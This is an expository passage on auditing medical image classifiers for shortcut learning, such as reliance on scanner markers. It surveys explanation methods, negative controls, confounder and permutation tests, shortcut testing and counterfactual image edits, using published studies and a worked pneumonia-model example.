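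Finally, they tested the suspected features by editing images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a negative control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these had a larger effect than the markers did on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700.

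These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks could react strongly to a marker, but not how much of their accuracy depended on markers. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and they reason that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both, such as the patient's position. The estimate is plausible, but they did not measure this share directly.

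The audit is still a clear success for explanation methods, because it identified specific features and confirmed them by experiment, but the conditions were favourable. It was already clear from the drop in performance that something was wrong, Zech and colleagues had warned about text on X-rays in their pneumonia study, and most of the suspects were easy to see. The audit also took many images. Janizek explains in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many.

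### Finding what nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they don't already suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In each experiment, on X-rays of hands and knees or photographs of dogs, they planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

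To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They counted a network as reliant if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is almost 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

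| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Reliant network on a tagged image, against an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, against the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.61 |
| Reliant network against normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present, but they also partly highlighted it for networks that didn't use it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that a network relies on it. On untagged images, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. The reliant network's heatmaps were therefore somewhat unusual, but an auditor could only know that by comparing them with a normal network's. All four methods did poorly with the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

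Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
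|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network that relied on the spurious feature. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on concepts that the user chooses, so someone has to think of the spurious feature first. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral. That suggests some doubt, but an audit needs a clearer result.

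In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that these similarity scores are hard to interpret and that explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train the classifier to distinguish the two, then tested it on the other 30 of each. With heatmaps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. On the second set, it succeeded even with images that had no planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes, where a person could see nothing wrong.

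This shows that the explanations contain the information, but it doesn't yet give auditors a usable tool. The classifier was trained on explanations from many networks with the same planted signal, and an auditor can't produce such networks without knowing what signal to plant.

Newer methods try to describe the responsible feature in words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of a recording that explain a prediction, have several audio-language models caption them, and use a language model to list recurring concepts. A person then reviews the list. In tests with controlled correlations, the method reliably exposed shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause. The auditor doesn't have to suspect laughter beforehand, but the captioning models must be able to recognize it.

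Other recent work measures reliance without naming the feature. *Hide and Seek* (2026) presents a method that attributes predictions to recognizable concepts. As the researchers made a planted shortcut more common, the method's scores tracked the change in the model's behaviour, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two image datasets. None of the three versions of a competing method did so reliably on both. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), the method flagged 79% of the datasets with a planted shortcut and none of those without one.

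### Screening recorded attributes

The ShortKit-ML toolkit combines more than 20 detectors. Its developers, Cajas and colleagues, tested 13 that need only a model's embeddings, the task labels and a recorded attribute such as sex. The toolkit can therefore screen many recorded attributes, but it can't identify one that nobody recorded.

In a controlled test, 12 of the detectors were run on artificial embeddings made from random numbers. A few of the numbers were shifted in one group relative to the other, with the shift measured in standard deviations.

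| Planted shift | Detectors that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| 0.5 | 7–8 of 12 |
| 0.8 or more | 8 of 12 |

Three of the detectors always raised an alarm, even when there was no shift, so five alarms are much weaker evidence of a shift than they seem. Requiring at least seven alarms eliminated the false positives but missed the 0.2 shift every time. Some search methods always find something, so an auditor should run any method on clean data first.

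On real chest X-rays from CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 detectors found sex in the embeddings across seven networks. Without the three unreliable detectors, the count was three to five out of 10. Simple classifiers trained on the embeddings usually detected sex but never race, while clustering detected both. An auditor who used only one type of detector could therefore miss an attribute. Three detectors based on how training proceeds detected nothing in the main X-ray tests, though one of them detected all three known gender correlations in CelebA.

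### When the shortcut never fails

Many of these methods need some examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose the portable scanner had taken all 1,000 X-rays with pneumonia and the fixed scanner all 1,000 without. A model that used only the scanner would make no errors, so there would be nothing to group. A weak network would find every image easy. ShortcutProbe would have no misclassified images to learn from. (It can fall back on the images with the highest error scores, but when Zheng and colleagues took these from the Waterbirds training set, most of which the network already classified correctly, the method barely helped.)

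Heatmap clustering has a milder form of the same problem. The heatmaps that highlighted the source tag formed their own groups because most horse photographs didn't have the tag. If every horse photograph had included it, there might have been only one group, though the auditor could still have noticed the bright corner in the heatmaps. Searching with a generative model doesn't require errors, but the model may merge two features that always occur together.

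Negative controls don't have this limitation. A new network trained on images with the lungs covered could still separate the two scanners perfectly, and its AUC of 1 would be an obvious warning. Negative controls are therefore especially useful for data like the COVID-19 collections, in which the source matched the label exactly.

| Method | Needed beforehand | What it returns | What it can miss | Main cost |
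|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph | Knowledge of how people collected the data | Possible sources of bias and what to adjust for | Causes nobody thought of; whether the model uses a feature | Time with the hospital's staff |
| Control on the input | Where the legitimate signal can appear | A warning about the dataset or model | Cues inside the hidden region | Masking images and training new networks |
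| Control on the label | A recorded label that shares the real label's biases | A warning about the dataset | Biases that affect only the real label | At least one new network per label |
| Heatmap clustering | Access to the network's internals | Groups of images with similar heatmaps | Contrast, blur and cues that move around | Human inspection |
| Error grouping | Labelled examples in which the shortcut fails | Groups of errors, or unnamed directions | Shortcuts that never fail in the data | Extra data and inspection |
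| Weak or early-stopped networks | Examples in which the shortcut fails | Easy and hard examples | Shortcuts that are hard to learn | A short training run and inspection |
| Generative models | Someone who can judge the features | Images that show how the classes differ | Features that it merges; often, whether the model uses them | Long training: about a week per network in the COVID-19 audit |
| ShortKit-ML | A record of each suspected attribute | The number of detectors that raise an alarm | Unrecorded attributes; whether the model uses them | Running many detectors |

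No published study appears to have run search methods and negative controls on the same planted shortcuts. ShortKit-ML comes closest, because it compares many detectors on planted and clean data, but it includes neither stripped inputs nor impossible labels. The COVID-19 audit used random patches as a negative control, but only to check suspected shortcuts it had already found. The table's comparisons are therefore based on separate experiments and on how each method works. A direct test could plant a corner tag and a contrast change at several strengths of correlation with the label, including a perfect correlation, and record which methods detect that a shortcut exists and which identify the feature.

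## Testing a named feature in existing data

Suppose the search points to the scanner, and the hospital's records show which machine took each of the 2,000 X-rays. The auditor can test whether the model's flags depend on the scanner using only these records and the model's existing outputs.

The model flags 86% of images from the portable scanner and 16% from the fixed one, a crude risk ratio of 5.4. Part of that gap only reflects the link between scanner and pneumonia, so the auditor should compare patients with the same diagnosis. Among patients with pneumonia, the model flags 95% on the portable scanner and 60% on the fixed one. Among patients without pneumonia, it flags 50% and 5%, respectively. Weighting the two diagnoses equally gives 72.5% for the portable scanner and 32.5% for the fixed one, a ratio of 2.23.

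It is also useful to report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and spurious feature. Here it is 50%, for patients without pneumonia on the portable scanner, compared with 87% for all images.

These figures are easier to interpret next to those of other models on the same patients. The severity-based model below is the one from earlier. It ignores the scanner but has the same flag rates for pneumonia patients, and it flags 5% of everyone else.

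| Measure | Hospital's model | Perfect model | Severity-based model | Rule "portable means pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in flag rates, all images | 70 points | 60 points | 61 points | 100 points |
| Gap with diagnoses in equal shares | 40 points | 0 points | 17.5 points | 100 points |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Average accuracy | 87% | 100% | 91.5% | 80% |

These measures help answer the second audit question, whether the model's output depends on the scanner, but not the first, which is about the data. The gap for all images is a poor guide, since even a perfect model has a gap of 60 points. The adjusted gap of 40 points is a much better guide, but severity could account for some of it. Worst-group accuracy shows which patients the model is least accurate for, but not why. The severity-based model scores only 10 points higher than the hospital's model,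 and with 200 images in the worst group, sampling error could move the 50% by about 7 points either way.

### Stratifying, standardizing and matching

*Stratification* means making the comparison separately within each group. The gap in flag rates between scanners is 35 percentage points among patients with pneumonia and 45 among the others. The corresponding risk ratios are 1.6 and 10, which look far less alike. An auditor should report the flag rates so that readers can calculate both the differences and the ratios.

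*Standardization* averages the groups' flag rates, weighted by a chosen mix of patients. The equal shares above come from the hospital's dataset, in which half the patients have pneumonia. If only 10% had it, the model would flag 54.5% of portable images and 10.5% of fixed ones. The ratio would rise from 2.23 to 5.2, although the model had not changed. The new ratio is close to the crude ratio of 5.4 only by coincidence. The gap between the two rates would be 44 percentage points, and it would stay between 35 and 45 for any mix.

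*Matching* creates a smaller dataset in which the groups are alike. The auditor could keep the 200 images in each of the two smallest combinations of diagnosis and scanner, and draw 200 at random from each of the other two. The scanner would no longer predict pneumonia in these 800 images, and the model's accuracy would fall from 87% to about 75%. Reweighting the original images gives the same estimate without discarding 1,200 of them. It can also reverse the link between scanner and pneumonia, which would reduce accuracy to 63%.

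In *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) measured a drop of this kind in real chest X-rays. They selected training images so that 95% showed either a woman without fluid around the lungs or a man with it. The network had an AUC of 0.985 on images with the same link between sex and fluid, 0.805 on images without the link, and 0.458 on images with the link reversed.

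Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluations alongside the usual breakdown by group, and they use causal graphs to work out when each is valid. Holding the diagnosis fixed is enough under *label shift*, where the groups differ only in how common the disease is, but not under *presentation shift*, where the disease looks different in each group, as in the invented hospital.

### The hip-fracture study

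*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used matching to test a fracture detector. The dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. The image model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same method also predicted all 19 other variables tested, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the scan was a priority order (0.79). Hospital variables alone predicted fractures better than the images did, with an AUC of 0.89.

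The researchers then made four smaller test sets, each with all 207 fracture images and a similar number of images without fractures. For the matched sets, they repeatedly chose the fracture-free image whose recorded variables were closest to those of a fracture image.

| How they chose the images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
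| Matched on these and on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model was no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that it did not recognize fractures, because the fracture images were the same in every test set. A model that could detect fractures should still have ranked those images above the matched images. An Australian model by Gale and colleagues did so, with an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched images, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in that test.

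Matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem. It is harder to tell which variables mattered most, because matching on the patient variables also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may partly reflect the scanner.

The Mount Sinai model was also deliberately simple. It shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers before predicting a fracture, so small cracks may have been lost. Gale and colleagues' model first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail. The Mount Sinai study therefore shows that a model can get all its measurable accuracy from associated variables, but it doesn't show that better networks usually do.

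This kind of reliance can also mislead a doctor who combines the model's score with what they know about the patient. If the score already reflects a recent fall, the doctor may count the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. The combined prediction had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

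### Tests that need only the model's outputs

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) introduced two tests that need only each case's true label, model output and recorded feature. Spisak calls the recorded feature a confounder, but the tests work equally well for a suspected spurious feature such as the scanner.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a small p-value |
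|---|---|---|
| Partial confounder test | Output is independent of the feature among cases with the same label | The output is related to the feature in a way the label does not explain |
| Full confounder test | Output is independent of the label among cases with the same feature value | The feature alone does not explain the model's success |

A small p-value is therefore bad news in the partial test and good news in the full test. The partial test works as follows.

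1. Estimate q(c | y), the probability of each feature value c given the label y.
2. Make shuffled copies of the feature that keep its relationship with the label. To do this, repeatedly pick two cases and decide at random whether to swap their feature values. Using the estimates from step 1, the odds of swapping are the probability of the two values after a swap, given the two cases' labels, divided by their probability before it.
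3. Measure how strongly the model's output is associated with the real feature and with each shuffled copy.
4. The p-value is the share of copies with an association at least as strong as the real one.

For the pneumonia model, a simple version of the partial test shuffles the scanner records among patients with pneumonia and, separately, among those without. The model would then flag about 732 of the 1,000 images labeled "portable" on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. It actually flags 860, so the partial test gives a very small p-value. The full test also gives a small p-value, because the model flags far more pneumonia patients than other patients on each scanner. The model's output is related to the scanner, but the scanner does not explain all of the model's success.

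The tests don't require retraining, so they are practical for an outside auditor. In simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test succeeded at least 94% of the time in detecting a feature that explained about 4% of the variation in the output. Its false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5% except when the data were extremely far from a normal distribution. Partial rank correlation, a common alternative, produced too many false alarms even when the data departed only mildly from normality.

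Spisak also used the partial test to check whether corrections removed bias from models based on brain scans. One model predicted autism diagnoses for 866 people scanned at many imaging centres, and its outputs depended on the centre. A popular correction called COMBAT reduced this dependence, but the test still detected it (p = 0.009). When the centre's estimated effect was instead subtracted from each measurement, the test detected no dependence.

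Later studies have applied both tests. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* (2025) used them to check whether head size explained predictions of behaviour from brain wiring. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (2026) tested the best models for seven sleep characteristics in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Age and sex partly drove every model except the one for being a morning or evening person, and did not fully drive any of them. But for most characteristics, models given only age and sex did about as well as models given brain scans. Passing the full test therefore doesn't mean the rest of the input adds anything useful, since in a large sample a tiny contribution is enough to produce a small p-value.

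### Shuffling labels within groups

The within-group shuffles mentioned earlier are called *restricted permutations*. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* gives this procedure.

1. Split the data into training and test sets.
2. In both sets, shuffle the labels within each value of the feature.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled labels and score it on the shuffled test set.
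4. Repeat this many times.

The scores can test two null hypotheses. The first is that the model has not learned the real signal, and its p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as good as the original score. The second is that the model has not learned the confounding signal. If that is true, the average shuffled score should be close to chance, which is 0.5 for AUC.

*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) demonstrated the test for real signal on artificial data. In one case, the original AUC was about 0.98 and the shuffled scores centred near 0.9, so the model had learned something beyond the confounder. In another, the original AUC of about 0.75 fell within the range of the shuffled scores (p = 0.59), so the test correctly found no evidence of real signal in data that contained none.

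The researchers then applied the method to models that detect Parkinson's disease from how people walk while carrying a phone. Participants with the disease were usually older, and age also affects walking. The models had AUCs above 0.81, but the shuffled scores centred around 0.7. When the researchers matched participants on age and sex, the shuffled scores fell to about 0.5. When they weighted the participants instead, some confounding remained, probably because the formula for the weights did not fit the data.

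The test for real signal is useful, but the shuffled scores are a poor measure of how much a model relies on the feature, because they usually include part of the real signal. Suppose the two scanners produced identical images, so no model could use the scanner. Of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 680 would still have a positive label after shuffling within scanners, because most were scanned with the portable scanner, where 80% of labels are positive. A model that recognized pneumonia perfectly would have an AUC of 0.68 on the shuffled labels, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it had learned to use the scanner.

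Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed replacing this measure with tests of the model's outputs, similar to Spisak's partial test, but the shuffling method is still in use. *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think* (Sinha and Raamana, 2025) uses restricted permutations to measure the bias under different adjustments, so that researchers don't simply adjust for every recorded variable. They should check that the real signal isn't inflating their estimates.

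### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how much information about an attribute a model contains and measured whether its errors also changed. They define a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This definition accounts for attributes such as age, which can be legitimate evidence about disease.

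They started with networks that detect effusion, or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age, then varied how its training signal affected the shared part of the network. A positive signal made the network encode age more strongly, and a reversed signal less strongly. They trained five networks at each of 25 signal strengths, for a total of 125.

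For each network, the researchers measured how accurately a simple model could predict age from the network's internal representation, and how much the network's rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, this suggests that they use age as a shortcut.

| Training data for effusion | Correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness | p-value |
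|---|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion about 3 years older on average) | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased (about 11 years older) | −0.668 | far below 0.001 |
| Balanced ages | 0.116 | 0.218 |

A larger prediction error means the network encodes age less strongly, so a negative correlation points to a shortcut. The method detected a shortcut where the researchers had strengthened the link with age, but not where they had removed it.

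They also tested whether networks that detect an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). The correlation is positive because this test measured how well race could be predicted, rather than the error in predicting it. Some networks were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

The result was different for the dermatology model, whose training data included patients with acne who were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. The model encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied with age even more than the biased effusion networks' performance did. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. For example, acne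 might look different in older patients, or their labels might be less accurate.

The acne result is weak evidence that there was no shortcut, because its correlation is not much weaker than the −0.224 that counted as a detection in the original effusion data. The method tests a training procedure, so a positive result does not prove that a particular trained model uses the attribute. It also does not measure how large the effect is.

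For the pneumonia model, the auditor would add an output that predicts the scanner and track the gap in flag rates between scanners among patients with the same diagnosis. If the gap shrank as the networks encoded the scanner less, that would suggest a shortcut. Equal overall flag rates would be the wrong standard here, since a perfect model would flag 80% of portable images and 20% of fixed ones. Brown and colleagues suggest that this standard may be better when an attribute has no known link to disease risk.

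### When these tests mislead

Errors in the recorded feature usually make a model's reliance on it look smaller. If the hospital recorded the wrong scanner for a random 10% of images, the adjusted gap would shrink from 40 points to about 27. Broad categories have a similar effect. In the Parkinson's data, dividing age into two groups missed a fair amount of the confounding.

Errors in the label can also make a sound model look biased. Suppose a model detects pneumonia perfectly, but the laboratory test is wrong for a random 10% of patients. Among patients with a positive test, the model would flag 97% of those on the portable scanner and 69% of those on the fixed one. The fixed-scanner group is smaller and a larger share of its positive tests are wrong, so the model correctly leaves more of its patients unflagged. The adjusted gap would be 28 points, even though the model ignores the scanner.

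A legitimate cause that accompanies the feature can also create a gap, as severity does in the hospital. Shortcut testing doesn't fully avoid this problem. Training a network to discard information about the scanner may also make it discard information about signs of severe illness, and either loss could shrink the gap.

Trying to remove a feature from the inputs can introduce new errors. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports that predictions improved slightly after the researchers removed the effects of sex, age and education. The researchers had expected the predictions to get worse, and they concluded that the removal procedure had leaked information about those variables into the predictions. An auditor who sees accuracy rise after such a correction should check for leakage before concluding that the correction worked.

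Tests that look only at the internal representation can detect information that the model's decisions do not use. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained to detect effusion. They could predict age about equally well from each network's representation, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. However, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data. Müller and colleagues found something similar with handwritten digits whose stroke thickness was correlated with the label. Rebalancing the training data raised accuracy from 79.3% to 88.4% on data with the correlation reversed, but thickness remained as easy to predict from the representation.

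All comparisons within a diagnosis also require *overlap*, meaning that each value of the feature occurs in each group. If every pneumonia patient had the portable scanner, the data would contain no flag rate for pneumonia patients on the fixed one. A model can also fail badly on combinations missing from its training data. In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel trained networks on pneumonia X-rays from one age group and normal X-rays from the other. The networks scored well on new images with the same pattern, but on a balanced test set they misclassified nearly all the images from the missing combinations, such as normal X-rays from the age group that had supplied only pneumonia cases.

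## Changing the feature and measuring the output

When the records contain no pneumonia patients on the fixed scanner, an auditor with access to the model can try to make the missing images. The auditor takes an X-ray from the portable scanner and replaces its *signature* (the text, markers, contrast and grain that come from the machine) with that of the fixed scanner. The auditor then runs the model on both versions. Both show the same patient, so severity is the same, even though nobody recorded it.

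On the causal graph, the edit removes the arrow from severity to scanner, because the auditor now decides which signature each image gets. Both back-door paths enter the scanner through that arrow, so the edit closes them even if the auditor hasn't measured or even identified the variables on them.

An edit can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. Painting out the shadow of pneumonia would also reduce the number of flags, which would be reassuring because the shadow is a legitimate basis for a diagnosis. The auditor still has to argue, from the task and the graph, that the scanner is not.

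### The average effect of an edit

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a feature C on a model f as

effect = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here E is the average over images, and do(C = 1) means that someone has set the feature to 1, as opposed to selecting images that already had it. With n images, the auditor estimates the effect by averaging the differences within pairs:

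effect ≈ (1/n) × Σ [f(image i, portable) − f(image i, fixed)]

Without the "do", the formula gives the crude difference between groups, which is 70 points for the pneumonia model.

Goyal and colleagues used pictures of red and green bars to show that the crude difference in a network's average output between colours can be much larger than the effect of recolouring the bars. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the crude difference was 0.21, but recolouring had an effect of 0.00. Even a perfect model would have a crude difference of about 0.20 on these pictures. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the crude difference was 1.00 and recolouring had an effect of 0.58.

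Suppose the auditor of the pneumonia model makes two versions of all 2,000 X-rays, one with each signature.

| Patient and original scanner | Images | Flagged with portable signature | Flagged with fixed signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable | 800 | 760 (95%) | 664 (83%) |
| Pneumonia, fixed | 200 | 144 (72%) | 120 (60%) |
| No pneumonia, portable | 200 | 100 (50%) | 76 (38%) |
| No pneumonia, fixed | 800 | 136 (17%) | 40 (5%) |
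| All | 2,000 | 1,140 (57%) | 900 (45%) |

The average effect of the edit is 12 points, so it accounts for 12 of the 40 points in the adjusted difference from the records, which used the same equal mix of diagnoses. The fault is still serious, because the portable signature alone would more than triple the false alarms among patients without pneumonia on the fixed scanner.

The auditor should also report how many individual outputs change. A net difference of 12 points means that the output changes for at least 240 images, and possibly more. If the model flagged 300 images only with the portable signature and 60 only with the fixed one, the average effect would still be 12 points, but 18% of the outputs would depend on the signature. *CEBaB* (2022), which applies the same approach to language models, defines the effect on a single input separately from the average for this kind of reason.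 The average can even be zero when every output changes, as with the invented model that passed every test on ordinary records, but comparing the outputs within each pair of edited images would reveal the changes.

### The other 28 points

Severity could explain the remaining gap among pneumonia patients. When every image has the fixed signature, the model still flags 83% of those originally on the portable scanner and 60% of the others. If the edit removed every trace of the scanner, this difference must come from the patients. As before, severity is a weaker explanation for patients without pneumonia, where the remaining gap is 33 points.

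The edit may also have left other signs of the scanner in the image. An editor that swaps the text and matches the contrast could leave the grain unchanged. Patients too ill to stand are X-rayed in a different position, and changing the text does not alter that. If the model uses these signs, 12 points probably underestimates its reliance on the scanner.

An auditor can look for leftover traces by training a new network to predict, from the edited images, which scanner took the originals. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the edits left no traces the network could detect. A higher AUC could come from leftover traces or from severity, which also helps to predict the scanner. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on RadCF, their X-ray editor, which separates each image into recorded attributes,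 such as the direction of the X-ray beam, and a code for everything else. A simple classifier could still recover the beam direction from that code with an AUC of 0.967. The code may therefore carry traces of the old direction into the edited image, although real differences between the patients could also contribute to the AUC.

Editing in stages can help: the text alone, then the text and contrast, then everything the editor can reach. If the effect keeps growing with each stage, the auditor has little reason to think the last stage reached everything.

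### Generated counterfactual images

Pasting is enough to change a text marker, but removing a pacemaker or changing the beam direction requires a generative model to fill in what the image would have looked like. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) removed pacemakers using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

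1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the real X-ray.
2. Estimate the clean image from the noisy one.
3. Give the estimate to a separate classifier that recognizes pacemakers, and calculate which change would make a pacemaker less likely. Penalize changes that move the image away from the original.
4. Remove a little of the noise while pushing the image in that direction.
5. In the later steps, restore the original wherever the estimate differs little from it, so that the changes stay in a small area.
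6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.
7. Run the disease model on the original and the edited image, and compare the scores.

The same procedure can insert a pacemaker. To validate the procedure, Weng and colleagues trained disease classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased cases had the spurious feature. At 50%, the feature and the disease were unrelated. The table gives the average absolute change in a classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

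| Disease and spurious feature | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The changes grew with the planted bias, as expected. But the scores of the classifier trained on balanced pacemaker data still changed by 0.12, a third as much as those of the most biased one. Its increases and decreases almost cancelled out, with averages of −0.01 and −0.02. The editing process may have disturbed the scores at random, which a measure that ignores direction would count as an effect.

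Xing and colleagues studied a case closer to the pneumonia example. They edited the beam direction, which is related to illness because patients who cannot stand usually have their X-rays taken from the front. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs at ten levels of planted correlation between fluid and beam direction. The share of predictions that changed after the edit rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. The AUC on real images with the same bias stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test showed the problem much less clearly.

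Even in the least biased training set, fluid was present in 17.9% of the images taken from behind and 9.9% of those taken from the front. The classifier could have learned this small correlation, so the 11% can't be attributed to the editor's error alone.

### RoentMod

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, asked whether models that score several diseases raise the score for one disease when another is present. Their editor alters a real chest X-ray to match a written request, such as a mass in the right upper lung. It combines RoentGen, an existing chest X-ray generator, with a standard image-editing procedure, and requires no further training.

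A radiologist and a radiology resident first checked 800 edited images, made from the X-rays of 100 patients without documented findings. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two conditions, emphysema and lung nodules, where the figures were 76% and 70%.

They then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the results. To make the models comparable, they converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores on the whole dataset. In all four models, adding one disease changed the scores for others. Scores from Google's ElixrB changed most for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+'s scores changed least, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58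 points.

Some of these rises may be correct, because the readers saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most other requests, and in 92% when the request was for fluid in the lungs. The researchers excluded images with unintended conditions outside the eight they studied, but this did not remove images with an enlarged heart, which was one of the eight. The changes in hernia scores are better evidence of a shortcut, because most edited images contained no condition that was medically unrelated to the request.

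### When the edit causes the change

An edit can change a second feature, as RoentMod's enlarged hearts show. A generator learns from data with the same correlations as the audited model's training data. If most portable images show very ill patients, a generator might make the lungs look worse whenever it adds the portable signature. The pneumonia model would then flag more images for a legitimate reason, and the auditor would blame the scanner. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that generating counterfactual images becomes harder as confounding in the data increases. Weng and colleagues tried to limit the problem by training their pacemaker classifier only on diseased patients, so that it could not use the disease to recognize a pacemaker.

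Better generators make fewer unintended changes when they edit a feature. Xing and colleagues checked whether editing the beam direction also changed the patient's apparent sex, using a classifier that recognizes sex almost perfectly on real X-rays. The classifier's predictions matched the recorded sex on 95% of RadCF's edited images, but on only 73% of those from an older type of generator.

Edits can also leave artefacts that nobody sees. Cooke and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their readers could judge only visible changes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a meaningless pattern can change the audited model's output and also fool the models used to check the edit automatically.

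A strong edit may produce an image unlike any real one, as black masks do. In the same 2026 study, small fixed edits barely changed the images, while large ones took them outside the range of real images.

Training on edited images can create a new spurious feature. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on both real and RoentMod images, it relied less on other diseases, but it tended to underpredict a finding when another was present. Each edited image was made to show one disease, so the model apparently learned that diseases exclude each other.

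### Placebo edits and planted shortcuts

A *placebo edit* goes through the same process as the real edit but changes nothing relevant, so it serves as a negative control for the editor. The auditor compares the model's output on the edited image with its output on the placebo, not on the untouched original. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used this design, pairing each edited image with a reconstruction from the same generator.

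Suppose the hospital's editor slightly blurs every image. The model flags 16% of the original fixed-scanner images and 28% after the editor gives them the portable signature. If the model flags 24% when the editor processes the images but keeps the fixed signature, only 4 points of the 12-point increase come from the signature.

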